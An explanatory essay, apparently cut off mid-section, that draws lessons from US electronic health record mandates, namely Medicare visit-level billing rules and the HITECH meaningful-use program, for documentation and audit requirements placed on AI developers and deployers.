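# What electronic health record mandates teach about documentation burdens for AI oversight

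## Why records are required, and who reads them

An electronic health record (EHR) is software in which clinicians keep, read and exchange a patient's medical record. In the United States, two federal policies did much to shape what clinicians put into it. Payment rules from the 1990s tied the price of a visit to the contents of the doctor's note, and a program Congress created in 2009 paid hospitals and doctors for adopting the software. Many clinicians now complain of long notes, copied text and evenings spent typing.

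Lawmakers have begun to place similar duties on artificial intelligence. The organisation that builds an AI system (the developer), and sometimes the one that uses it in its work (the deployer), must keep process documentation. These records cover the steps people took, the tests they ran, and the decisions and changes they made, as distinct from the results. American health care has about thirty years of experience with detailed federal rules on records. What does that experience suggest will happen when AI developers and deployers must keep process documentation?

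### What a clinical note is for

A clinical note is the text a clinician writes about one visit or one day of care. Its oldest use is teaching. *For Whom the Note Scrolls* (Wise, 2024) traces written cases back to Egyptian papyri of about 2000 BC, which apprentices studied. Daily patient logs became normal only in the 18th and 19th centuries. At the Charité Hospital in Berlin, staff began to record examinations and diet orders for purely administrative reasons, and teachers then noticed how much students learned from preparing these records. Bedside charts also gave the whole team a shared record.

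For more than a century each doctor or hospital decided what went into a note. In the 1950s Lawrence Weed, a professor of medicine at Yale, grew worried about the "chaotic" notes of the residents (doctors in training) there. He later proposed a fixed order, with the patient's own account first, then the findings, the assessment and the plan. Weed wanted colleagues to be able to follow the reasoning. He also wanted the student to go through "the labor of organizing his thoughts", so writing the note had value even if nobody read it again. Wise points out that patients were not among the readers Weed had in mind.

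The *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation & Management Services* (1995) set rules for doctors billing Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. The guidelines list the uses of a record as planning and monitoring care, communication among clinicians, review and payment of claims, evaluation of quality, and data for research and education. The record may also serve as a legal document to verify the care. Payers want it to confirm where the service took place, whether the patient needed it, and whether the doctor reported it accurately. The guidelines also set out how much a note must contain to support each visit level, the billing grade that determines the price of a consultation.

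Hospitals also answer to a regulator. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021), a rule for hospitals that take part in Medicare, requires the record to contain information that justifies the admission and continued stay, supports the diagnosis and describes the patient's progress. Hospitals must keep records for at least five years. They may release the originals only in accordance with the law, a court order or a subpoena, so a note can be used in court.

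Patients were the last readers to gain access to medical records. A 1973 article in a leading medical journal proposed that doctors give patients their records, but a federal requirement to provide fast online access took effect only in April 2021. *Individuals' Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* (Richwine, 2025) reports that 65% of people were offered online access and used it in 2024, up from 25% in 2014. Among portal users, 82% of those whose clinician had encouraged them to use the portal opened the notes in their records, as did 57% of the rest.

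A clinical note now has at least six audiences: the next clinician, the author who needs a reminder, the patient, the payer, the court and the regulator. They want different things from it. In interviews for *Quality of outpatient clinical notes*, 163 clinicians, nurses, patients and administrators named 20 elements of a good note. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a conflict between the needs of clinicians and payers, because doctors are often unsure what is wrong with a patient but the billing system has no diagnostic code for "I don't know". Giving patients access also changes what doctors write. In a Swedish survey that Wise cites, two-thirds of oncologists said they were more restrictive about what they put in notes once patients could read them. In a large American survey, 22% of physicians thought that sharing had made their notes less valuable to other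 clinicians. Both figures are self-reported, and nobody compared the notes themselves.

Adding a reader to a record takes almost no effort from that reader, because the writer does the work. *25 by 5 Initiative to Reduce Documentation Burden on U.S. Clinicians* (2021), the report of a symposium run with the American Medical Informatics Association, attributes much of the growth in paperwork to governments and private insurers treating clinicians' time as essentially free.

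### Process documentation in AI

Five kinds of record come up repeatedly in AI regulation. To see how they differ, suppose a company builds software that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys it.

The company's model card is a structured description, perhaps two pages long, of the model's purpose, data, tests and limits. It might say that the model learned from applications for office jobs, that it makes more mistakes with applicants over 55, and that nobody should use it to select apprentices. The technical file is much longer. It gives the sources of the training data, the reasons for excluding some of it, the dated results of each round of tests and the changes between versions. The European Union's AI Act requires such a file for systems that it classes as high-risk. The software writes a log automatically as it runs. The log might show that at 10:14 on 3 March, version 2.1 ranked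 application 4417 thirty-eighth, and that a recruiter moved it up to fifth. An incident report describes a failure. For example, it might record that a faulty update caused the tool to reject all 212 applicants with a gap in employment from 9 to 12 May, and that the company has since withdrawn the update.

In a safety framework, a developer of very capable general-purpose models publicly explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. A framework might commit the developer to test whether each new model gives real help to a person trying to make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back until particular safeguards work.

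These records cover both process and results. Most of a model card describes the model itself, and only the sections on data and testing explain how people made it.

Overseers ask for process records because much of an AI system's development leaves no trace that an outsider can inspect. An inspector can question a trained model and study its answers, but cannot work out from the numbers that make up the model which data the developers threw away, how many unfavourable test runs came before the published one, what warnings staff raised, or who decided that the system was ready. Unless somebody wrote these things down at the time, an outsider must rely on the memories of people with an interest in the answer. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), a paper about software that checks AI systems against several laws at once, says that most regulatory audits of AI depend on documentation as their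 primary source of evidence, a claim it takes from earlier literature rather than its own count of audits. It adds that the evidence is scattered, since different people document different phases of the work, and that existing templates deal with technical capabilities more than with legal duties.

Documentation can also help the person writing it. Yang and colleagues had 12 practitioners fill in an extended model card, which took 28 minutes on average. The participants found it mentally taxing but useful for thinking about their own system's design, which is close to what Weed hoped for from medical students. The study was too small and short to show whether they would still find it useful after filling in dozens of cards.

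### Four facts about any required record

Hospital notes and AI safety frameworks are very different documents, but we can compare them by who writes them, who reads them, what depends on them, and how anyone checks that they are true.

*Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) covers two Seattle teaching hospitals, where the note writers were mostly residents and hospital physicians who had looked after the patient that day. At an AI company, the engineer who ran a test can write the record, or a compliance officer can write it after asking the engineer about the test some months later. Using a compliance officer saves the engineer time, but the record then depends on the engineer's memory.

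Staff at the same hospitals opened notes often, which suggests that notes were more than billing documents. Payne and colleagues used auditing software to see who had opened 250 notes. Even without counting physicians on the patient's own team, they found 4,036 views, about 16 per note, by nurses, consultants, therapists and others. Staff opened notes signed before noon more often than later ones, but 29% of all notes were signed after 4 p.m. The software could not show whether people read the notes they opened. The result also doesn't hold everywhere. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* found that eye doctors and their staff in one academic practice reviewed notes very little.

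A record may affect payment, permission or liability. A clinical note can affect all three, because it supports a bill, helps the hospital meet the conditions for taking part in Medicare, and may be used in a lawsuit. AI records mainly affect permission and liability. Nobody pays a developer according to the contents of its technical file, although a customer who insists on seeing the file before signing a contract comes close. This gives some reason to doubt that the failures billing causes in health care records will occur in the same form in AI oversight.

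Checking whether a record is true is the hardest of the four. A payer who reviews a claim compares the bill with the note, but no one can compare the note with the visit. The federal hospital rule requires a date, a time and an authenticated author for each entry, which establishes who wrote it and when, but not whether it is accurate. Better checks take more work. Payne and colleagues collected 4,938 notes, but physicians had to compare them with the previous day's by hand, so the main review covered 88 pairs. In one note, the plan still read "will obtain MRI" although the results of that scan already appeared elsewhere in the text.

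Software can now do some of this reading. Yang and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to compare a model card with five laws in under two minutes, for about $3, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts. But the tool relies on the developer's own description, so if that description is false, the assessment will not apply to the real system. Logs partly avoid the problem of a forgetful or self-interested author, though somebody still chooses which events the software records.

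### Burden, failures and benefits

Documentation burden is the work that producing required records adds beyond what the task itself needs. The review *Defining Documentation Burden (DocBurden) and Excessive DocBurden for All Health Professionals* found 153 articles on the subject, only 28 of which defined the term. It proposes using "burden" for the expected load of necessary documentation and adding the word "excessive" for anything beyond that. AMIA's definition, which other researchers have since adopted, already includes the excess. It refers to stress from "excessive work" and attributes it to a mismatch between the usability of the software and the demands of clinicians and regulators. In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) count the effort of finding, interpreting and reconciling data as well as time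 at the keyboard, and they consider any single figure for the share of a nurse's shift that this burden takes up indefensible.

All of these definitions depend on first deciding what the task requires, which is easier in medicine. AMIA holds that notes exist for patient care, so billing, legal and regulatory uses should not take up clinicians' time and attention. This does not transfer well to AI, because technical files exist mainly for overseers to read, while oversight is a secondary use of clinical notes. For AI, excess documentation is better understood as whatever neither the engineers nor the overseers use. Even in medicine, the burden is hard to measure. The AMIA symposium aimed to cut it by three-quarters within five years but did not settle on a way to measure it.

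Critics of health record mandates describe six failures, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI.

| Failure | In health records | What it would look like in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Note bloat | An author adds today's assessment below yesterday's until the note runs to thousands of words | A technical file gains a section with each new rule and never loses one |
| Copying | Yesterday's plan stays in today's note after staff have carried it out | The risk assessment for version 3 repeats the text for version 1 |
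| Records written for payment | A doctor records details because a higher visit level depends on them | A developer writes up whichever tests win a sale or market access |
| Lost time and burnout | A doctor finishes notes in the evening | Engineers fill in forms in hours they would have spent on testing |
| Compliance on paper only | A hospital attests to using a function that its staff ignore | A company publishes a procedure that its staff do not follow |
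| Records nobody reads | A clinic files notes that colleagues never open | An authority receives files that it has no staff to examine |

The evidence for these complaints varies in quality. Researchers can directly measure the length of records and how much of the text was copied. Burnout is harder to measure, and according to the review of definitions, nobody has quantified its link with documentation burden well, although the two often appear together.

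Electronic records also brought benefits. Bogale, Derseh and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, pooled 42 studies and found that the odds of death were about 6% lower with electronic records (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). The effect is small and the studies disagree. Of the 32 that looked at full EHR systems, about two-thirds found no significant difference and two found higher mortality. Only four of the 54 studies in the wider review were randomised trials. The comparison is also between having the software and not having it, so it doesn't show whether any particular item that a rule required in the note helped patients.

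Patients' access to their records is the clearer gain. Richwine reports a rise in use, and Wise lists studies in which patients who read their notes remembered their treatment plans better, were more likely to take their medicines and trusted their doctors more. For staff, Xie and colleagues found no uniform effect of digital systems on nurses' workload. The most credible improvements came where a system removed duplicate entry, transferred data automatically, made information easier to reach or fitted the ward's existing routines.

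## Payment rules that counted items in the clinical note

Each visit level has its own billing code, and the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the list. A visit by an established patient, meaning someone the practice has seen in the previous three years, has five possible codes, 99211 to 99215, and each higher code pays more.

Medicare introduced this scheme in 1992 so that doctors in every specialty would earn the same for the same kind of visit. Hill (2003), in *How to Get All the 99214s You Deserve*, reports that doctors soon needed clearer guidance on where one level ended and the next began. The early definitions relied mostly on adjectives, and the American Academy of Family Physicians complained that little distinguished a "limited" examination from an "extended" one. Green, in *HCFA’s E/M Documentation Guidelines*, cites audits in which well-intentioned doctors coded identical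 services as much as two levels apart. To make payment fairer, Medicare issued documentation guidelines in 1995 and a second version in 1997, and let doctors choose between them. Doctors came to resent the counting that the guidelines required.

### What doctors had to count

Until 2021, the history, the examination and the medical decision making determined the billing level of an office visit. For an established patient, two of the three had to reach the level billed.

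A history had four parts: the reason for the visit, the story of the present illness, questions about symptoms in up to 14 parts of the body (the review of systems), and the patient's past, family and social history. The *1997 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* (1997) list eight elements for the story of the illness, among them location, severity and duration. Each part had its own thresholds. One to three elements made the story "brief", and four made it "extended". Questions about two to nine systems made the review extended, and ten made it complete.

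The 1997 version lists individual examination findings in tables, each marked with a bullet, and the doctor counted bullets. The 1995 version counted organ systems instead, and people disagreed on how many each grade of examination required. Hill taught practices that a "detailed" examination covered five to seven systems, but Ohio BWC's *E&M Services 1995 vs 1997 Guidelines* (2005), a comparison by the state's workers' compensation agency, gives two to seven for the grade below "detailed".

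Decision making had three factors: the number of diagnoses or treatment options, the amount of data to review, and the risk to the patient. Two of the three had to reach a given level for the visit to qualify at that level. The guidelines gave a table of examples for risk, but described levels of the other two factors only with words such as "limited", "multiple" and "extensive". Score sheets assigned points to them instead. FPM's *99213 vs. 99214* (2018), a tip sheet in a journal for family doctors, advised readers to look for three points' worth of diagnoses or three points' worth of data. The guidelines thus set firm numbers for the parts of a visit that are easiest to count, but used adjectives to grade the doctor's judgment, which is what a patient with a difficult illness most needs.

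### One level 4 visit under both sets of rules

A 67-year-old man with high blood pressure, diabetes and coronary artery disease, all stable, returns for a routine check. The doctor asks how he has been, examines him and continues his prescriptions. This is a level 4 visit (code 99214) under the rules both before and after the 2021 reform, but the criteria differ.

| | Until the end of 2020 | Since January 2021 |
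| --- | --- | --- |
| What sets the level | Two of history, examination and decision making | Decision making alone, or total time |
| History | Reason for the visit; four elements of the illness, or the status of three chronic conditions; two to nine body systems; one item of past, family or social history | Whatever is medically appropriate, with no effect on the level |
| Examination (1997 version) | Twelve listed findings in two or more systems, or two findings in each of six systems | Whatever is medically appropriate, with no effect on the level |
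| Decision making | "Moderate" on two of three factors: multiple diagnoses or options, moderate data, moderate risk | "Moderate" on two of three factors, for example two stable chronic illnesses and prescription drug management |
| Time, as an alternative | 25 minutes face to face, more than half of it on counselling or coordinating care | 30 to 39 minutes in total on the day |

Under the old rules, the man's three conditions and his prescriptions made the decision moderate. Hill gives a very similar case as an example. The doctor needed one more component, and the history was the easier one to meet. It was enough to record the status of each condition, his answers about his heart and breathing, and that he doesn't smoke. The doctor could do this in four or five lines without counting bullets.

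Under the current rules, he qualifies on decision making alone. The AMA's 2023 table of decision-making levels lists two or more stable chronic illnesses as a moderate problem and prescription drug management as an example of moderate risk.

A fairly short note could therefore support a level 4 bill even in 2019. The 1997 guidelines also let doctors refer to an earlier review of systems by its date, with a line on what had changed, and let staff or the patient fill in part of the history. The *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* (2020) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, went further by letting doctors focus on what had changed since an established patient's last visit, without recording the full list again.

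### Why a template of normal findings pays

If the same man had only well-controlled high blood pressure, the prescription would still count as moderate risk. But with one stable problem and no test results to review, the other two factors would be low, so the decision making would be low and the visit would belong at level 3.

Only two of the three components were needed, though. Hill advised doctors to start from decision making, but noted that nothing in the codes or guidelines required it to be one of the two. A detailed history and a detailed examination would support level 4 on paper, however simple the problem. A doctor could document a detailed history by noting briefly how long the patient has had high blood pressure, what his home readings are, that the tablets help, that he has no headaches, chest pain or breathlessness, and that he doesn't smoke.

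The examination needed twelve findings. Here are twelve from the 1997 table:

- blood pressure, pulse and temperature, which count as one finding and which a nurse may take
- general appearance
- eyelids and conjunctivae
- pupils
- outside of the ears and nose
- lining of the nose
- lips, teeth and gums
- throat
- neck
- thyroid
- effort of breathing
- tapping on the chest

The guidelines accepted the word "normal" or "negative" for parts of the body without symptoms, but an abnormal finding required a description. Somebody can therefore write a normal finding before the patient arrives, because the entry needs no information about that patient. A template does this with a pre-written form or block of text that fills part of the record automatically, and a few lines cover all twelve findings.

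Hill put the average gap between the level doctors billed and the level they had earned at $27. If a template lifted nine of a doctor's 30 daily visits by one level, it would bring in $243 a day. (Hill used nearly the same arithmetic for an honest purpose, to show doctors what they lost by billing too little for work they had done.)

Suppose the doctor took the man's blood pressure, looked him over, watched him breathe and felt his neck. The template has also recorded eight findings that the doctor never looked for. To make the note true, the doctor must find and delete those eight, which takes time and lowers the visit's billing level by one. Leaving them in takes no time. The text will also usually be right, because most people's pupils and gums are normal, so the next clinician is unlikely to notice that nobody checked. The doctor never has to type anything false. The same paragraph appears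 the next time the man comes in.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) called the result overdocumentation, which *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014) defines as inserting false or irrelevant text to create the appearance of support for a higher-level bill. The report adds that some systems produce extensive text from one click on a checkbox. Frayha (2025) writes in *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes* that templated examinations "might or might not reflect" what the doctor did in the room. Studies of copied and templated text have measured how often the two differ.

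In its 2020 guide, CMS tells doctors not to use the volume of documentation to choose a level and requires every service to be medically necessary, so the level 4 bill for controlled blood pressure would have broken Medicare's rules. But the same guide opens its general principles with "If it is not documented, it has not been done." A doctor worried about an audit would take more notice of that sentence, because an auditor who has only the note can spot a missing item but not an invented one.

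### What the inspectors found

HHS OIG's *Coding Trends of Medicare Evaluation and Management Services*, published in 2012, found that doctors billed higher-level codes more often for every type of visit between 2001 and 2010. Medicare payments for these visits rose 48%, from $22.7 billion to $33.5 billion, while Medicare Part B payments as a whole rose 43%. About 1,700 doctors consistently billed the higher levels in 2010, although their patients were similar in age and diagnosis to those of other doctors.

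Upcoding, meaning billing a higher level than the care supports, would produce that pattern, but so would doctors learning to bill correctly. The inspectors had not reviewed the records behind the 1,700 doctors' claims. The AAFP offered other explanations for the trend: a decade of coding courses, software that made it easier to record work doctors had always done, and more chronic disease.

Two years later, for HHS OIG's *Improper Payments for Evaluation and Management Services Cost Medicare Billions in 2010*, professional coders compared a random sample of claims with the notes behind them. They judged that 42% of the claims were coded too high or too low and found that 19% lacked documentation. The inspectors estimated the improper payments at $6.7 billion, or 21% of what Medicare spent on these visits. Claims from the high-billing doctors were more likely to be wrong. According to WGBH's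 *Medicare Frequently Overpays Doctors for Patients Visits* (2014), doctors who billed the wrong level billed too high more often than too low.

However, Hill cites a study of family doctors' visits with established patients in which the doctors chose a lower level than expert coders in 33% of visits and a higher one in 16%. The two results need not conflict, since the studies covered different doctors and years, and family doctors may code more cautiously than others. Fear of a fraud investigation also pushes doctors towards lower codes. Because errors are this common in both directions, a wrong code is weak evidence of intent. The coders also worked from the notes, so if a template had recorded an examination that never took place, they would have counted the claim as correct. The 42% therefore leaves out this kind of error.

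Medicare's contractors, the private firms that pay its claims and look for fraud, also worried about near-identical notes. Twiddy (2014) reported that the inspectors would look into contractors' accounts that more and more claims for different services had identical documentation. In *Identical Documentation*, the American College of Cardiology warned its members about copying and about "automated negatives", the pre-filled denials of symptoms in templates. The American Hospital Association (2012), replying to a letter from the health secretary and the attorney general, agreed that cloning records and upcoding "should not be tolerated".

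The contractors were poorly placed to catch copied or padded notes. When HHS OIG questioned all 18 in 2013, 15 reported that they could identify overdocumentation in an electronic record, but only nine that they could identify copied text. A reviewer can spot irrelevant text within one claim, but has to compare several claims to find copying. Only three contractors used audit logs, the software's automatic record of who changed what and when. These figures are self-reported. OIG also noted that doctors could copy and pad notes on paper, but that the software had made it easier. None of these reports determined how much of the rise in billing came from copied or padded notes.

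### The same software in other countries

If American notes are long because of the software, doctors abroad who use the same software should write long notes too. Two publications have tested this with data from Epic, which makes one of the most widely used EHR systems.

Downing, Bates and Longhurst (2018) reported in *Physician Burnout in the Electronic Health Record Era* that American clinical notes were on average nearly four times as long as those in other countries. They attributed the difference to text included for payment and compliance, while notes elsewhere contained mainly essential clinical facts. Their article is a short opinion piece with a simple comparison of averages.

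*Assessment of Electronic Health Record Use Between US and Non-US Health Systems* (Holmgren, Downing and colleagues, 2021) compared outpatient clinicians in 348 American health systems and 23 elsewhere. It used the software's usage data from January to August 2019, before the reform. American clinicians spent 40.7 minutes a day on notes, compared with 30.7 minutes elsewhere. Software generated 77.5% of the text in American notes, through templates, copying and similar tools, and 60.8% abroad. The difference in time remained after adjustment for the organisation's size and type and the number of patients a day.

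American notes were four times as long but took only a third more time, which fits the account above, in which most of the extra text takes the writer very little time. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough. But other figures in the same study suggest that payment rules alone don't explain the difference. Americans also spent 19.5 minutes a day on orders for tests and drugs, compared with 8.75 for the other clinicians, and 12.5 minutes on messages, compared with 4.8. These gaps were proportionally far wider than the gap for notes, which took up only about ten of the 31 extra minutes a day that Americans spent in the software. Rules that counted items in the note explain none of the time spent on messages, so something else about American medicine adds to doctors' time in the software.

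Several things besides the visit-level rules could explain why American notes are longer. American doctors deal with many insurers, each with its own forms. They report quality measures, and they have reason to fear being sued, which encourages them to write more whatever the payer wants. Countries also divide work differently between doctors, nurses and secretaries, and their mix of primary and specialist visits may differ. Twenty-three systems are a small sample, and a foreign hospital that buys expensive American software is probably not typical of its country. The comparison shows that the software alone does not explain long notes, but it cannot separate the effect of the visit-level rules from that of other features of American health care.

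### After the counting stopped

On 1 January 2021 Medicare stopped using history and examination to set the level of office visits. Doctors still take a history and examine the patient as far as they think appropriate, but the price depends on decision making or on the doctor's total time that day. CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026) shows the same approach for most other kinds of visit from January 2023. The AMA, which wrote the new definitions, called the change the first major overhaul in more than 25 years and blamed the old rules for "time-wasting note bloat and box checking". In the earlier example, the visit by the man with controlled blood pressure is now level 3 however many normal findings the template adds to the note.

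This is close to a natural experiment, since the government stopped rewarding counted items on a known date. It is not a clean one because every American practice changed on the same day, leaving no comparison group. Other changes also overlapped with it. The American College of Cardiology's *Coding Alert! New Changes for Office and Other Outpatient Services* (2020) told members that the payment values of these codes would go up at the same time. The pandemic was still changing who came to the doctor and how, and the rule on patients' online access to their notes followed in April 2021.

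The first change was in the levels clinicians billed. *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change* (Apathy, Hare and colleagues, 2022) followed about 300,000 clinicians who used Epic from September 2020 to April 2021. The share of visits billed at level 3 fell by 2.4 percentage points to 38.5%, and level 4 rose by 0.9 points to 40.9%. Level 5 rose by 1.9 points to 10.1%, an increase of more than a fifth. Note length and time in the software barely changed. The study cannot show whether the higher levels were deserved. Some doctors had probably been billing too little for hard decisions because they had not written down enough history, and the new rules let them charge for the decision. Others may have found "moderate" easy to claim.

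The rise continued a long trend. According to Hill's figures, family doctors billed 16% of their visits with established patients at level 4 in 1999. The groups are different, but counting items in the note had not kept billing levels down, and they did not return to their earlier levels when the counting ended.

Fox's *Epic Research shows note bloat increased by 8%* describes a study by Epic's research arm of 1.7 billion notes by 166,318 outpatient clinicians from May 2020 to April 2023. Nearly 90% of clinicians became faster. The average note grew from 4,628 characters to 5,002, while the average time spent on a note fell from 5.4 minutes to 4.8. Those averages work out to about 860 characters a minute at the start and 1,040 at the end, far faster than most people can type, so a growing share of the text must have been entered without typing. The study ended before AI tools that draft notes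 from recorded consultations had spread widely, which complicates any later comparison.

About 40% of the clinicians shortened their notes, and they came from every kind of specialty. Average note length fell in organisations that cut back on copying and on tools for inserting text. In organisations where notes grew, use of the insertion tools held steady and copying increased. These are correlations, and the company sells the tools, though finding that they go with longer notes doesn't obviously serve its interests.

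Notes kept growing after Medicare stopped paying for the extra text, partly because of habit. A template written in 2012 for the old rules keeps inserting its paragraph until somebody edits it, and nobody is paid to edit it. Frayha mentions an adviser to the AMA who suggests that doctors ignore their old templates, start from a blank screen, and build new ones from what they find they need. Until 2023 the counts still applied to hospital visits, so doctors who worked in both offices and hospitals had a reason to keep writing notes the same way. Frayha gives a different reason, which is that notes have many other readers whose demands Medicare's change did not affect.

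The new rules also count items. Under the AMA's table, a doctor can reach the moderate level for data by listing any three items from the tests ordered, the results reviewed, the outside notes read and an account from someone other than the patient. Each distinct test counts separately, so doctors have a reason to mention every one, and pasting in the results is the quickest way. Time spent on a long note can also be billable, because CMS counts note-writing when two clinicians share a visit and add up their minutes.

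The 2021 change is good evidence that withdrawing a reward does not shorten records within two or three years, but the reward may still have lengthened them originally. The templates, habits and other readers remained after it ended and could have kept records long.

### When a record is written for what it earns

Payment influenced clinical notes most where it rose in steps. A doctor who had recorded eleven findings had a reason to add a twelfth, whether or not it was relevant to the patient, and with five payment levels the next one was nearly always within reach. A pass-or-fail rule gives the writer a reason to record only enough to pass.

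The payment steps alone would not have led doctors to pad their notes if writing down each item had taken as long as carrying it out. On paper, a doctor had to spend time writing down twelve findings, though many used cheat sheets and printed forms to save time. Software cut the writing time to almost nothing. The payer could see only the note, so recording a false "normal" carried almost no risk. The person who gained from the extra text seldom had to read it the next morning.

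The 2021 reform ended payment for counted findings, but clinicians could still add text to notes with little effort, and Medicare still could not observe the visit. This may be why billing changed within months but the notes did not get shorter. An AI developer could face the same conditions without any billing code. If an authority or a large customer graded technical files by the number of safety tests listed, and the developer's software could write test reports automatically, the developer would have a strong incentive to list hundreds of easy tests that the system was sure to pass. However, an outsider with access to the system could rerun some of those tests, whereas Medicare cannot repeat a consultation.

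## Paying for electronic records: certification and self-reported compliance

The second federal policy that shaped American medical records was the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which became law in February 2009. Under the act, the government paid hospitals and clinicians for "meaningful use" of EHR software that had passed a certification test. From 2015 it cut Medicare payments to clinicians who could not show meaningful use.

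### From use to payment

Medicare paid clinicians an annual incentive equal to 75% of their Medicare charges, up to a cap that fell with each year in the program. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017), a doctor who began in 2011 could collect $18,000 in the first year and $43,720 over five years, while one who began in 2014 could collect at most $23,520. Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, offered up to $63,750 over six years, but no clinician could collect from both programs in the same year.

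Congress set three conditions. Clinicians had to use certified software in a meaningful way, including for prescriptions, connect it so that it could exchange information with other systems, and report on the quality of their care. CMS turned these into objectives and raised them in stages. Stage 1, from 2011, concentrated on capturing data. A clinician had to meet 15 core objectives and five more from a menu of ten. Stage 2, from 2014, had 17 core objectives and a menu of six, from which clinicians picked three. Each objective came with a measure, which was either a one-off action or a percentage. These are some from Stage 1:

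| Objective | What the clinician had to report |
| --- | --- |
| Electronic prescribing | More than 40% of permissible prescriptions sent electronically |
| Problem list | An entry, or a statement that there are no known problems, for more than 80% of patients |
| Smoking status | An entry for more than 50% of patients aged 13 and over |
| Drug interaction checks | The function was switched on for the whole period |
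| Exchange of clinical information | At least one test of the software's capacity to exchange it |
| Patient lists (from the menu) | At least one report listing patients with a specific condition |

Another core measure required doctors to give patients a visit summary, a short account of the consultation, within three business days for more than 50% of office visits. The count covered any 90 consecutive days in the first year and the whole calendar year after that. Suppose a doctor saw 600 patients in the 90 days, some of them more than once, for a total of 1,000 visits. The denominator is the number of visits, so if the staff provided summaries on time for 460 of them, the result is 46%. The doctor fails the measure and would have needed 41 more summaries to pass.

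The software counted visits for doctors and displayed the result on a dashboard, so the figure's accuracy depended on the vendor's formula. The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, filed in May 2017 against the software vendor eClinicalWorks, describes a dashboard that counted only one visit per patient. In the example, the denominator would shrink to 600. If staff usually remembered the summary at a patient's first visit but forgot it later, 330 of those 600 visits might have one. The dashboard would then show 55%, and the doctor would pass.

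The doctor then made an attestation, formally stating that they had met the requirements, by entering the numerators, denominators and yes-or-no answers on a CMS website. The site could check that the doctor's identification number was valid and that Medicare had not already paid, but not whether the numbers were right. CMS could audit the claim later, so clinicians had to keep their supporting documents for six years. In January 2013, CMS also began auditing some claims before paying them.

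### Who bought the software, and who would have bought it anyway

Hospitals adopted electronic records very quickly. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* puts the share of hospitals with an EHR at 9.4% in 2008 and 83.8% in 2015. The 2008 figure counts only hospitals with a "basic" EHR, which has a specific set of functions, so the remaining hospitals did not necessarily work on paper alone. *Pre-pandemic assessment* found that average adoption of individual functions rose from 36% in 2009 to 91% in 2019. The share of hospitals with electronic physicians' notes rose from below 20% to nearly 90%.

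By 2024, 91% of office-based physicians and more than 99% of general hospitals had a certified EHR, according to *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program.

Some of this would have happened without the money, since computers were spreading everywhere. The best estimate of the program's effect comes from comparing eligible hospitals with those the law left out, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015. According to University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the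 payments and 14.2 afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, it grew by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 afterwards.

Annual growth in adoption sped up by 11 points among eligible hospitals and by 3.2 among ineligible ones, which leaves about 7.8 points a year that the general trend does not explain. Over the five years from 2011 to 2015, that adds up to about 39 points, a little more than half of the total rise among eligible hospitals. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* concludes that the adoption would not have occurred without the federal investment, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

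The comparison is good but imperfect. A psychiatric hospital needs different software from a general hospital and may have had less to choose from. Ineligible hospitals may also have bought systems partly because the program had enlarged the market, in which case the estimate is too low. If vendors were too busy with subsidised customers to serve anyone else, the estimate is too high.

General hospitals received $21 billion. In comments carried by Medical Xpress (2017), Adler-Milstein granted that "it may not feel like money well spent right now" but expected that it would a decade later. That decade is nearly over, and the evidence on deaths and on patients' access to their notes suggests real but modest gains. Much of the later benefit depended on hospitals having the software at all.

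### Box-ticking and the exchange of records

Buying software did not ensure that doctors used it well. Clinicians complained that the measures turned care into box-ticking, and the wording of the measures gives their complaint some support. An eye doctor had to record smoking status for the same share of patients as a lung specialist. Doctors could satisfy the measure on drug interaction checks by leaving the function on, even if they dismissed every warning unread. A practice could satisfy the measure on patient lists by printing one list of its diabetic patients and filing it, although the purpose was to improve those patients' care.

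CMS had to start with requirements that a small practice could meet in its first 90 days with unfamiliar software, so it introduced them in stages. The later stages required more, but by then practices had organized their work, and vendors had designed their screens, around the early measures.

This approach weakened the exchange of records between systems most, though Congress had made exchange one of the three conditions. Stage 1 required one test of the software's capacity to exchange information, and the test did not have to succeed. Sending a summary when a patient moved to another clinician was optional, and the summary did not have to be electronic. A hospital could therefore collect its full payment without exchanging patient records with other systems.

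Vendors also had a commercial reason to make exchange difficult, because customers who can take all their records with them can leave for a competitor. Certified software had to let a practice export summaries for all its patients in one operation. The Justice Department said the eClinicalWorks product could not do this, and one employee wrote internally that the company probably did not want "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data". The body that had certified the product did notice this gap in spring 2015, after customers had complained to the company. This evidence comes from a lawsuit and concerns only one vendor, so it cannot show how common such reluctance was.

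### One hundred clinicians and their paperwork

In 2017 the inspector general tried to estimate how much of the money had gone to clinicians who had not met the requirements. The audit covered $6.09 billion that Medicare paid to 250,470 clinicians from May 2011 to June 2014. The inspectors excluded clinicians whom CMS's audit contractor had already examined and a few under investigation, then drew a simple random sample of 100 from the rest and asked for the evidence behind each attestation.

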